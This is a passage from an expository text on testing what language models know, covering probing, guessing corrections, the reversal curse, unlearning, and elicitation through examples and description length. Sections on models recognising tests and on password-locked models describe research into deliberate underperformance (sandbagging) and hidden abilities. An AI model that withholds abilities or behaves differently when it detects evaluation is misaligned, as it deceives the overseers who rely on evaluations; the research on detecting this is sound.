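Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that seemed to violate it. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. A network of this size has 68 connection weights if every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, plus five other adjustable numbers called biases. Each of these numbers helps determine the outputs for many propositions, in combination with many of the others. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition caused a given output.

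They also trained a Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The differences between the two networks were spread across the weights, and no part stood for the added proposition, whereas in an older kind of computer model of memory one could point to the part that held it. They concluded that if human memory works like this, then beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them do not exist, any more than phlogiston does. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* describes this as the most widely debated argument from neural networks to the non-existence of beliefs.

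Some critics doubted that such networks could hold more than a few propositions, but language models have since made that objection obsolete. Other philosophers denied that everyday talk of belief implies anything about how the brain stores information. On their view, Henry can believe that the keys are in the refrigerator even if no separate part of him holds that belief.

Another reply was that the missing beliefs are in the activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take a characteristic pattern of values, and that pattern might be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last for years, while an activation pattern lasts only while the network processes the input. Critics then proposed that the belief is the lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so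 nobody can say that one was active and another inactive, whereas we can say this of Clouseau's beliefs.

The most important reply for a tester is that the network might store propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system could delete only that sentence. The paper conceded that discovering such a scheme would seriously undermine its argument, but said there was no reason to expect one.

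Later work on editing facts makes Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion doubtful for language models, but it does not establish that each fact has its own part of the model. Budding discusses experiments from 2022 in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered weights in a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such edits usually carried over to other wordings of the same fact and left most unrelated facts alone, which is roughly what one would expect if the model held the fact separately. But Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other layers worked about as well, so changing an answer does not show where the original fact was. The edit may have overridden it from somewhere else.

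### Davies on rules in networks

In "Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks" (1990), Davies asked whether a single process in a network handles all the inputs that belong together. Such a process could be spread over many weights, so his test does not require the neat separation that Network A lacked. He placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge of a rule, which a program has if it looks the rule up in a database, and mere conformity, which requires only that the program's outputs fit the rule.

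Network A's training included "Dogs have legs" but neither "Cats have legs" nor "Cats have scales". It correctly classed "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, which Evans's learner of whole sentences could not have done. But random guessing would get both right one time in four, so these two successes are only weak evidence of a common process.

Davies himself doubted that networks with widely distributed representations could have tacit knowledge. He thought inputs could trigger a common process only if they shared some feature. In such a network, the activation pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no feature that all inputs about coffee share.

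Budding replies that similarity is enough. In a language model, words with similar meanings have nearby vectors, so the model can process them in the same way even if they share no identical feature. Edits that succeed across different wordings support this, although Budding calls the evidence preliminary. However, the wording-bound model correctly completes a sentence about the founding of the WHO and fails a question with almost the same meaning. Models evidently do not always process similar inputs in the same way, so a tester has to establish a common cause for each fact rather than assume one from how language models work in general.

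### Evidence of a common cause

On this view, saying that a model knows the WHO began in 1948 means that something in the model contributes to its answers wherever the year matters. The most direct way to check is to alter the suspected cause. Every answer that depends on the year should then change, and answers about other organisations should not. If the model had memorised each answer separately, the alteration would affect only one of them.

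Patterns of loss give indirect evidence. Suppose a model knows the founding years of 40 organisations, which are independent facts. It correctly answers when each was founded and how old each was in 2000. After further training on unrelated text, it fails ten questions of each kind. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, they would have 2.5 organisations in common on average, and nine or more only about once in 2.8 million such tests.

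Besides chance, another alternative is that the model learned both answers about some obscure organisations poorly and separately, so that both were easy to lose. The tester can reduce this problem by choosing organisations that appear about equally often in the training text.

If retraining a model on the direct questions also restores its answers about ages, the two kinds of answer probably have a common cause. But a model that had just learned the years for the first time could also work out the ages, so only answers about organisations left out of the retraining can show that the old knowledge survived.

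Evans's rat and Stich's isolated grammar rule are both reasons to test more than one use of a fact. A model with access to the WHO's founding year should be able to say that the WHO is older than NATO, which dates from 1949, and to correct a text that says the WHO was founded in 1951. When a model fails one of these tasks, the tester can put the year in the prompt and try again. If the model now succeeds, it could already do the task but lacked access to the year. If it still fails, the task was too hard, and the failure doesn't show whether the model had access to the year. Neither Evans nor Stich says how many uses are enough, so reporting which tasks the model passed is more informative than giving a single verdict.

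A model can fail all these tests of structure and still be able to give the answer. The speaker who learned 100 separate sentences understands each one. Similarly, a model might hold the founding year as several unconnected associations, each tied to a different wording. If unlearning removed one association, the others would remain, and a tester who tried only the wording used in the unlearning would wrongly conclude that the year was gone.

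## Testing by asking questions

The results of asking a model questions depend on which questions the tester picks, how they word them, how they get and score the answers, how they allow for guessing, and how well the model must do to count as knowing something. Researchers learned how much these choices matter from a test that used the simplest option for most of them.

### From one blank to many wordings

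Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the blank correctly, and mainly scored whether it ranked the right word first out of about 21,000. BERT-large, the best model they tried, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of some 34,000 facts from the public database Wikidata. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would have scored 22.0%. The right word was among BERT-large's top ten about 60% of the time, so the model seems to know about a third of the facts if the tester allows one guess, but well over half if the tester allows ten.

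Petroni and colleagues used one sentence pattern for each kind of fact and argued that their scores were a lower bound, since another pattern might have worked better. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this with 328 patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". They also made the task easier by letting the model choose only among plausible answers. BERT-large got 48.1% of the facts right with the original patterns, 65.7% with at least one pattern and 29.5% with every pattern. A program that always gives the most common answer never contradicts itself, and it got 23.1% right with every pattern. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence of knowledge when the answer is easy to guess.

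BERT reads the words on both sides of a blank, but today's chatbots write from left to right. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) points out that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate what these chatbots know. Testers now mostly ask questions instead.

### Choosing and wording the questions

A good question has one right answer, which does not change over time and is hard to guess. Calderon and colleagues built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and discarded any fact if a web search returned several answers to one of its questions. They then asked about each fact in two wordings and two directions.

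Asking a question in more wordings gives fuller evidence of what a model knows but makes the results harder to interpret. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on about 20 rewordings of each problem, which changed its tone, names or order but kept its answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording. Its score was 99.2% if it had to answer at least one wording of a problem correctly, and 38.2% if it had to answer every wording correctly.

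The lowest figure is less alarming than it looks, because this standard becomes stricter with every wording the tester adds. A model that independently got each wording right 95% of the time would pass all 21 only about a third of the time (0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34). The average drop in accuracy from rewording can be much smaller. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found drops of 6 to 10 percentage points for two small models. The standard behind the highest figure becomes easier to meet with each added wording. On a four-option question, someone guessing afresh on each of 20 wordings would be right at least once 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.75²⁰).

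Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests, but they compared whole distributions of scores, in which gains on some facts can offset losses on others. Thakur and colleagues counted changes on each problem separately, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. To judge whether a network knows one particular fact, a tester has to look at the individual answers.

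Text before the question can also change the answer. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, started with facts that a model could state in two wordings, then contradicted it until it accepted a false answer. When they asked again in the same conversation, one small Llama model answered 16 of 46 questions correctly. When they replaced that conversation with a neutral exchange, it answered 42 correctly. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a similar effect when a prompt contains text that contradicts what a model learned in training. With one question template, two models gave the memorised answer 0% and 2% of the time, and with another both gave it about 95% of the time. To find out what is in the weights, it is safer to start a new conversation for each question and leave out any text that suggests an answer.

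### Drawing and scoring the answers

Using only the model's most probable answer requires little compute and gives the same result each time. Drawing many samples also reveals the second or third most probable answers. If the developer exposes the probabilities, the tester can compare candidate answers directly, without sampling noise. Asking the model whether a statement is true helps when the answer would otherwise be long or hard to grade.

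These methods can disagree about the same fact. Suppose a model is asked what year the WHO was founded, and it gives 1949 a probability of 40%, 1948 a probability of 35%, and other years the rest. When asked whether a given year is correct, it says yes 80% of the time for 1948 and 85% of the time for 1949.

| Method | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | 1949 | Does not know |
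| Eight samples, more than half must be right | Passes about one time in nine | Usually "does not know" |
| Eight samples, one right answer is enough | Passes 97% of the time | Usually "knows" |
| Most probable of 1946, 1948, 1950 and 1952 | 1948 | Knows |
| "Was it 1948?" | Usually yes | Usually "knows" |
| "Was it 1948?" and "Was it 1949?" | Says yes slightly more often to 1949 | Does not know |

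The first four rows come from the same two probabilities, so the 35% is more informative than any of the verdicts. The last two rows show that this model answers yes to almost any statement, which is why a true-or-false test needs false statements as well as true ones.

Comparing the probabilities of candidate answers can also mislead when the answers are phrases, because a model may give a correct answer a low probability if its wording is unusual. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a method that scores each option by its most probable paraphrase, and reports that this narrowed the gaps between models' scores in different languages. This suggests that part of those gaps came from the wording of the options.

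### Correcting for guessing and setting the bar

Suppose a model has a fraction *k* of the facts and guesses the rest, with a success rate of *g*. Its score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so *k* = (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). On two-choice questions, where *g* = 0.5, a score of 62% implies that the model has only 24% of the facts.

*g* is hard to choose because a model can often do better than choosing randomly among the options. One of Petroni and colleagues' sentences had to be completed with the original language of *Mon oncle Benjamin*, which anyone who recognises French could work out from the title. If BERT-large had guessed the most common answers when it lacked a fact, *g* would be 22.0%, and its score of 32.3% would mean that it had about 13% of the facts. A never-taught baseline gives a better estimate of *g*, since it can use the same hints without having learned the facts. The formula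 also assumes that the model is not avoiding the right answers.

Calderon and colleagues asked four questions about each fact and collected eight answers to each question. A model met their standard for a fact only if most of its answers to every question were right. A model choosing at random between a right and a wrong answer would pass one question 36% of the time and all four less than 2% of the time. By this standard, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, which had encoded 95–98% of the facts, still failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts when they had to answer immediately.

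A strict standard suits someone who plans to rely on the model's answers, but it would mislead a developer who wants to show that a fact is gone from the model.

### Facts available in one direction only

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent and asked for the celebrity, it succeeded only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. GPT-4's training might have taught it to avoid questions about private individuals, so the researchers also tested models without such training. Those models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

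Berglund and colleagues also fine-tuned models on facts about invented people. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) gives the example "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and reports that, given the description, a model trained on such sentences was no more likely to produce the right name than any random word. Testing on real facts can hide this problem, because the web probably contains the most common ones in both directions, as *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes.

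The reversal curse seems to come from the order of words in the training text. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in controlled experiments that models trained on both orders did almost equally well in both directions. It concludes that models understand inverse relations such as parent and child, so a failure to understand them does not cause the curse.

Calderon and colleagues still found a reversal curse on their Wikipedia facts, but the gap was much smaller. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Letting the model reason before answering cut the gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. This suggests that the models had linked the two halves of each fact and only had trouble producing the answer.

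A tester also has to check that the reverse question is fair. "Which organisation began in 1948?" has many correct answers, so a model that doesn't mention the WHO has not failed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always produce a valid question.

### Facts a model can recite but not reason with

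Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models learned to give everyone's birth month with perfect accuracy, but they could not reliably answer whether someone was born in an even-numbered month unless they first wrote down the month, even after training on 25,000 examples of such questions. GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people as late as May 2024.

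This complicates the advice to test several uses of a fact. A model that has stored the founding year of the WHO might fail a question about whether the WHO is older than NATO only because it had to answer in one word. Letting it write out both years first rules out that explanation.

### Indirect questions and cues

Indirect questions can also succeed where direct ones fail. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied six unlearning methods to three models, then tested the models with direct questions and six kinds of indirect question. One of the facts was that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and an indirect question about it might be "On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship?"

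One unlearning method removed 59.0% of a Llama model's original accuracy on direct questions and 63.5% on chains like the one about Louis Joseph. It removed only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards, from a consequence that does not hold to a premise that must be false. Another method removed 80.4% of a Qwen model's accuracy on direct questions, while its accuracy on the backward questions rose slightly.

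Qian and colleagues also sampled five new answers to questions that the unlearned models had failed. In 14 of the 18 combinations of model and method, the models recovered a larger share of the indirect questions than of the direct ones. In one combination, they recovered 56.3% of the indirect questions and 42.4% of the direct ones. The share was larger for direct questions in three combinations and equal in one.

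Some of these recoveries may be lucky guesses, because there are few continents, a name can suggest one of them, and the model gets five attempts. The measure of forgetting also does not correct for guessing. Putting the same indirect questions to a model that was never taught the facts would show how much of the recovery depends on the original knowledge.

In "Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words" (1966), Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone reported a similar effect in people. They had students learn lists of words that belonged to categories. Students who received the category names as cues recalled more words than those who did not. When the students without cues were then given them, they recalled words they had just missed. Those words had been in memory, but the students could not reach them without the cues. Guessing is a problem here too, since a person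 who never saw the list might still say "dog" when given "animal".

### Reasoning time and tools

A model that reasons before answering can produce its own cues. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with reasoning on and off, drawing up to 100 answers to each question. Most of the questions required only a single fact, so there was little to work out, but reasoning still raised the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

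Part of the gain came from the extra computation. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Related facts that the model recalled while reasoning contributed more. When the researchers removed any statements that gave away the answer and put the remaining facts in the prompt, the model kept most of the gain with reasoning switched off. Invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

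Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered no more than 20% of the facts that their tests classed as not encoded. If the models had mainly been working out the answers from other facts, the difference might have been smaller.

A model that can search the web may look up the founding year, so a correct answer would not show that its weights store the year. A tester who wants to know what users could achieve with the model should test it with the tools those users would have, and report that score separately. Solved examples in the prompt can also raise a score, but they may teach the model something in the process.

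### What 300 failures show

Suppose a tester asks a model the same question 300 times, in separate conversations, and never gets the right answer. If the model's chance of success on each try is *p*, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

This holds only if the tries are independent. If the software always picks the most probable token, all 299 tries give the same answer and count as one. A rate just under 1% would still produce almost 10,000 correct answers in a million attempts. Most importantly, the limit applies only to that way of asking. The same model might answer correctly half the time if it could reason first, and no number of failures without reasoning would rule that out.

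A single success can be much stronger evidence when the answer is hard to guess. 300 random guesses would include the right year from a known century 95% of the time, but they would include the right name from a million equally plausible ones in only about one of every 3,300 tests.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model answers a tester as it would answer anyone else. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish records of 413 tests from records of 333 real uses. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies scored higher than that company's older ones. A model that recognises a capability test could deliberately underperform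 on it.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily act on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 open-weight models could tell tests from real use better than chance, but many relied on the format. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the best score was only 0.622. Across experiments, recognition, changes in behaviour and the researchers' ability to control the effect were only weakly related. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

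Quiz questions are especially easy for a model to recognise as tests. A tester can compare a model's quiz answers with its performance on ordinary requests that need the same facts, such as correcting the dates in a draft article. If the model does much better on the ordinary requests, the quiz has underestimated what it knows, though the reason could be either the quiz's wording or the model recognising it as a test. If the model does equally badly on both, it may lack the facts or be withholding them in both settings.

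## Testing with a few examples: finding knowledge or teaching it

When a model gives wrong answers, a tester can show it some solved questions of the same kind and then ask again. The tester can put these examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, or briefly fine-tune the model on them. If the model then does well on a wide range of new questions, it probably had the ability already, because a handful of examples seems too little to teach it. But the examples may have taught it, so the tester has to work out how much they could have contributed.

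### What a few examples can supply

Suppose a model gets 40 of 80 two-choice questions about founding years right, about what guessing would produce. The tester then puts ten solved questions about other organisations in the prompt, and the model gets 60 right. Guessing would do that well only about once in 230,000 tests. The examples may have shown the model what sort of answer the tester wanted, but if the founding years are independent facts, the years must have come from the weights.

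This reasoning fails if the questions contain a pattern. If the earlier of the two years is usually correct, ten examples are enough to teach a model to pick the earlier one. A baseline model that was never taught the facts would also improve after seeing the same ten examples, which would reveal the problem.

Skills are harder to judge, because a few examples may teach part of the skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not effectively provide the capability itself. By this standard, it is reasonable to ask a model to imitate a professional translator, but not to give it a French–English dictionary. A few solved examples fall between these two prompts, and for a simple skill they may provide as much of the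 capability as the dictionary does.

Giving the same examples to different models can help show whether the examples taught an ability or brought out one that was already there. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports fine-tuning three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 pieces of written-out reasoning from another model, DeepSeek R1. The version with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) recovered substantial reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion improved only slightly or got worse at reasoning, although they became better at predicting such text. If the 29 examples had been enough to teach reasoning, the smaller models should have gained more from them. However, the large model may learn faster, so the result supports the view that it already had the ability but doesn't prove it.

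### Models with abilities known to be hidden

Testers usually can't check their conclusions, because nobody knows exactly what an ordinary model can do. To address this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They measured the models' full performance with the password, then fine-tuned the models without it and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

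| Task | Locked model built from | Source of good demonstrations | What fine-tuning on them recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | GPT-4 | Nearly all, with few examples |
| Mathematics problems | DeepSeek-7B-Math | GPT-4 | Nearly all, with few examples |
| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Reference explanations | Much with few examples, but never all |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Mistral-7B | Correct answers | Nearly all, but only with a few hundred examples |

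On the first three tasks, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The exam questions may have needed more because each answer was just one of four letters, which carries at most two bits of information, while a solution to a coding problem runs to many tokens.

When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, performance in the other areas also recovered, usually as fully as it did after training on a mixture of areas. This held even when each area had its own password, although the results for exam questions varied by subject. Demonstrations from one subject are unlikely to teach another, so broad recovery is better evidence of existing ability than recovery on near-copies of the examples.

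Poor demonstrations worked less well. After fine-tuning on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below their hidden level, however many examples they received. The shortfall in explaining code errors probably had a related cause, since the locked model could not imitate the reference explanations well. It came close to its full performance when the researchers instead used explanations from the strong model it had been trained to match. A tester with mediocre demonstrations may therefore wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability.

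Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training without demonstrations, using only judgments of whether the model's own answers were correct. In one version, the model produced 640 answers per round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining errors. It worked poorly for mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution, which left few correct answers to train on.

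These results help a tester interpret a failure. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a hidden ability or to lack it, and that brief fine-tuning would recover a hidden ability 95% of the time and never appear to recover an absent one. If fine-tuning doesn't recover the ability, the chance that it is hidden falls from 50% to about 5%. If the demonstrations are poor and would recover only half of hidden abilities, the chance falls to 33%.

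It is unclear which recovery rate applies to an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong behaviour into most of their models, which may have made it unusually easy to bring back. In a toy task, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked by later fine-tuning. The researchers consider their results more informative about deliberate underperformance than about abilities that are hard to elicit for innocent reasons.

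In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that need fewer resources, using ordinary password-locked models and a new kind whose hidden abilities were meant to be harder to elicit. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the real ability of both kinds, but activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability of the new kind. Combining methods seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever a tester can do it.

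Greenblatt and colleagues found that a solved example in the prompt was not enough on multiple-choice questions, so whether prompting works also depends on how the ability is hidden. Success with examples in the prompt is good evidence about the original weights, because prompting does not change them, but if the examples fail, the tester still has to try fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) likewise found that training on one correct demonstration fully brought out the hidden ability in every model that had one, but it warns that treating an unusually large gain as proof of hiding can produce false positives.

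### Counting the bits that training takes from examples

"A few examples" is a vague measure, since one example may be a single letter and another a page of reasoning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead measures excess description length, the number of bits of generalisable information that fine-tuning takes from its examples and puts into the model.

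A model that predicts answers can also be used to compress them. If two people share the model, one can send answers to the other in a code that uses short messages for likely answers and long ones for unlikely answers. An answer to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. An answer with a probability of one half takes one bit, one with a probability of a quarter takes two, and one with a probability close to one takes almost none.

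Now suppose Alice has a set of questions and their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's current probabilities, and Bob decodes it. Both then train their copies on that answer, so the copies stay identical, and they use the updated model for the next one. This is called prequential coding, from "predictive" and "sequential". By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights.

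The total length of Alice's messages is the sum of the costs, each measured before the model trains on that answer. Part of this information improves the model's predictions on new questions. The rest is what even the trained model would still need in order to identify the answers to the same number of new questions. Excess description length (EDL) is the total minus this remainder:

EDL = Σᵢ (−log₂ *pᵢ*) − *nL*

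Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer to question *i* just before training on it, *n* is the number of training questions, and *L* is the trained model's average loss per question on a set held out from training. A tester can calculate these from ordinary training records. Training may go through the examples several times, but only the first pass counts towards the sum, because Alice has to send each answer only once.

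Suppose the tester uses five yes/no questions, such as "Was the WHO founded in 1948?", with a random mixture of correct answers.

| Question | Probability of the correct answer before training on it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Total | | 1.62 |

If the trained model assigns each correct answer to held-out questions a probability of 0.95, encoding five of them would take about 0.37 bits. The excess is 1.62 − 0.37, or about 1.25 bits.

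Now suppose an untaught model trains on five independent facts. It gives each correct answer a probability of 0.5, so each answer takes one bit to encode and the total is 5 bits. The model may memorise all five facts, but they do not help with the held-out questions, whose answers still take one bit each. The excess is 5 − 5 = 0. The untaught model received more information from its examples than the first model did, but none of it was useful for new questions.

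The first model's improvement was much larger than the information it received. Its loss on a held-out question fell from 1 bit to 0.07, which would add up to a reduction of about 926 bits over 1,000 such questions. If the questions concern independent facts, the information that produced this reduction must already have been in the model's weights.

With only five questions, chance has a large effect on the result. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting how much the figure varies between sets of examples or between random orders of the same set. The figure also depends on the training method. If the model had learned more slowly, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and then reached the same final performance after further passes, the excess would have been about 2.36 bits instead of 1.25. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same training method.

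The measure can be negative if training makes the model worse at new questions. Donoway and colleagues prove that its average is not negative if no training step is expected to increase the model's error on new questions.

### What simple cases show about the measure

Donoway and colleagues use a series of toy models to explain how the measure behaves. If the answers are random, a model can memorise the training set but cannot improve on new questions, so the expected excess is zero however long it trains. Testers can therefore check their work by shuffling the answers among the questions. If they still find a large excess, they have made an error or left some pattern in the data.

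Another toy model shows how one example can have a large effect. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One solved example can show which kind of reply the user wants. If a model is choosing among eight equally likely rules, and each gives a different answer to the first question, then seeing that answer provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information and leaves only one rule.

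A yes/no answer could do the same if only one of the eight rules predicted "yes" and the answer was "yes", but the tester would need some luck. On average, a yes/no question provides at most one bit of information about which rule is correct.

When a task has many parts, the excess per example can rise before it falls. Suppose a model has to learn ten separate things, each example teaches one at random, and learning each thing saves one bit on every question that needs it. By the toy model's formula, the average excess is about 0.18 bits per example after 5 examples, 0.30 after 18 and 0.10 after 100. The average starts low because most held-out questions need something the model has not yet learned, and it falls later because most new examples repeat what the model has already learned. When a model already has the ability, Donoway and colleagues expect the excess per example to fall from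 the start, because the first examples are the most useful.

The average can hide learning that applies only to rare questions. If a model learns a rule that lowers its loss by one bit on 5% of questions, its average loss falls by only 0.05 bits. A tester who cares most about that 5% should measure it separately.

Learning the format of the answers can also look like finding knowledge. Suppose the examples all say "The founding year is" and then give the year. A model that was never taught the years learns to predict those four words, so its average loss falls sharply after very few examples, even though it still can't predict the correct year. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. For founding years, a tester also has to allow for the model learning which years are plausible, and testing a model that was never taught the years can show how much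 this lowers the loss.

A small excess is therefore ambiguous, and a tester has to consider it together with the score on held-out questions:

| What the model had before training | Excess description length | Score on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| An ability it already showed | Near zero | High from the start |
| An ability it did not show | Small | Rises sharply after a few examples |
| No ability, but one it can learn from the examples | Usually large | Rises as the examples cover more of the task |
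| None of a set of independent facts | Near zero | Stays at chance |

*Bits That Count* tests the measure on real models, using tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform about as well. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of the model's maximum performance.

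The most convincing evidence comes from changing what a model knows and then repeating the test. Donoway and colleagues first taught models a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation. The models then needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the target task, and their results looked like those of models with an existing ability. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they knew what explained the difference. When they shuffled the answers, the excess fell to almost zero.

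Excess description length measures only improvement in prediction. Donoway and colleagues say it does not measure knowledge "in any philosophical sense", and a model might improve by using a shortcut. Their analysis also covers only training on examples with correct answers, not training on rewards.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Another way to measure what a model already has is to ask how much anyone would need to add to it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. They write this as C(T_δ), where T is the task and δ the score. If the program can also use a model with weights *θ*, the complexity becomes C(T_δ | *θ*). The information the model contains about the task is the difference:

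I(T_δ; *θ*) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | *θ*)

For example, a program that solves school mathematics problems on its own would have to handle both language and arithmetic, while one that can use a capable language model might need little more than a prompt.

The definition is meant to make the superficial alignment hypothesis precise. Under this hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, language models acquire almost all their knowledge in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches them which style or format to use. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version, many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one if that program can use a pretrained model.

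They looked for short programs that added a prompt, fine-tuned the model on a few examples, or added a small set of extra weights. A program's length included its code and any data or weights it contained, but not standard software libraries. The programs used the model's own predictions to compress their examples and prompts, so text that the model predicted well took up very little space.

| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
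|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B after pretraining | School mathematics | 0.54 kilobytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B after pretraining | School mathematics | About 150 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B after pretraining | English to French | 0.50 kilobytes | 34.4 points |
| Olmo3-7B after pretraining | School mathematics | About 625 kilobytes | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo3-7B with random weights | School mathematics | Any length tried | 1.1% at best |

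Without adaptation, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% in mathematics, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.6 in translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The shortest programs mostly used prompts, and the code for those took up 3,704 bits. The two shortest programs in the table were 4,358 and 3,992 bits long. If both used prompts, the prompts themselves took up only a few hundred bits.

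The model with random weights is a baseline without pretraining. It had the same design as the pre-trained model, but no program they tried got it above 1.1%. This is strong evidence that the short programs did not teach school mathematics by themselves. It does not show that the pre-trained model had already learned to solve these particular problems, because pretraining might instead have made it much quicker to learn from examples.

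Some abilities took much longer programs to bring out. After pretraining, SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score in mathematics. That is roughly the size of all its weights, so the program could have replaced the model entirely, and its success is weak evidence of what the original model knew. After the developers trained the model further, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. That further training included the problems' training data, which may explain some of the change.

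Critics of the hypothesis pointed out that performance often keeps improving as models train on more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the chosen score. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% with half a kilobyte, but going from there to 78.4% took nearly 300 times as much. A tester might therefore say that the ability was already there or that it took training, depending on whether they report only the lower score or only the higher one.

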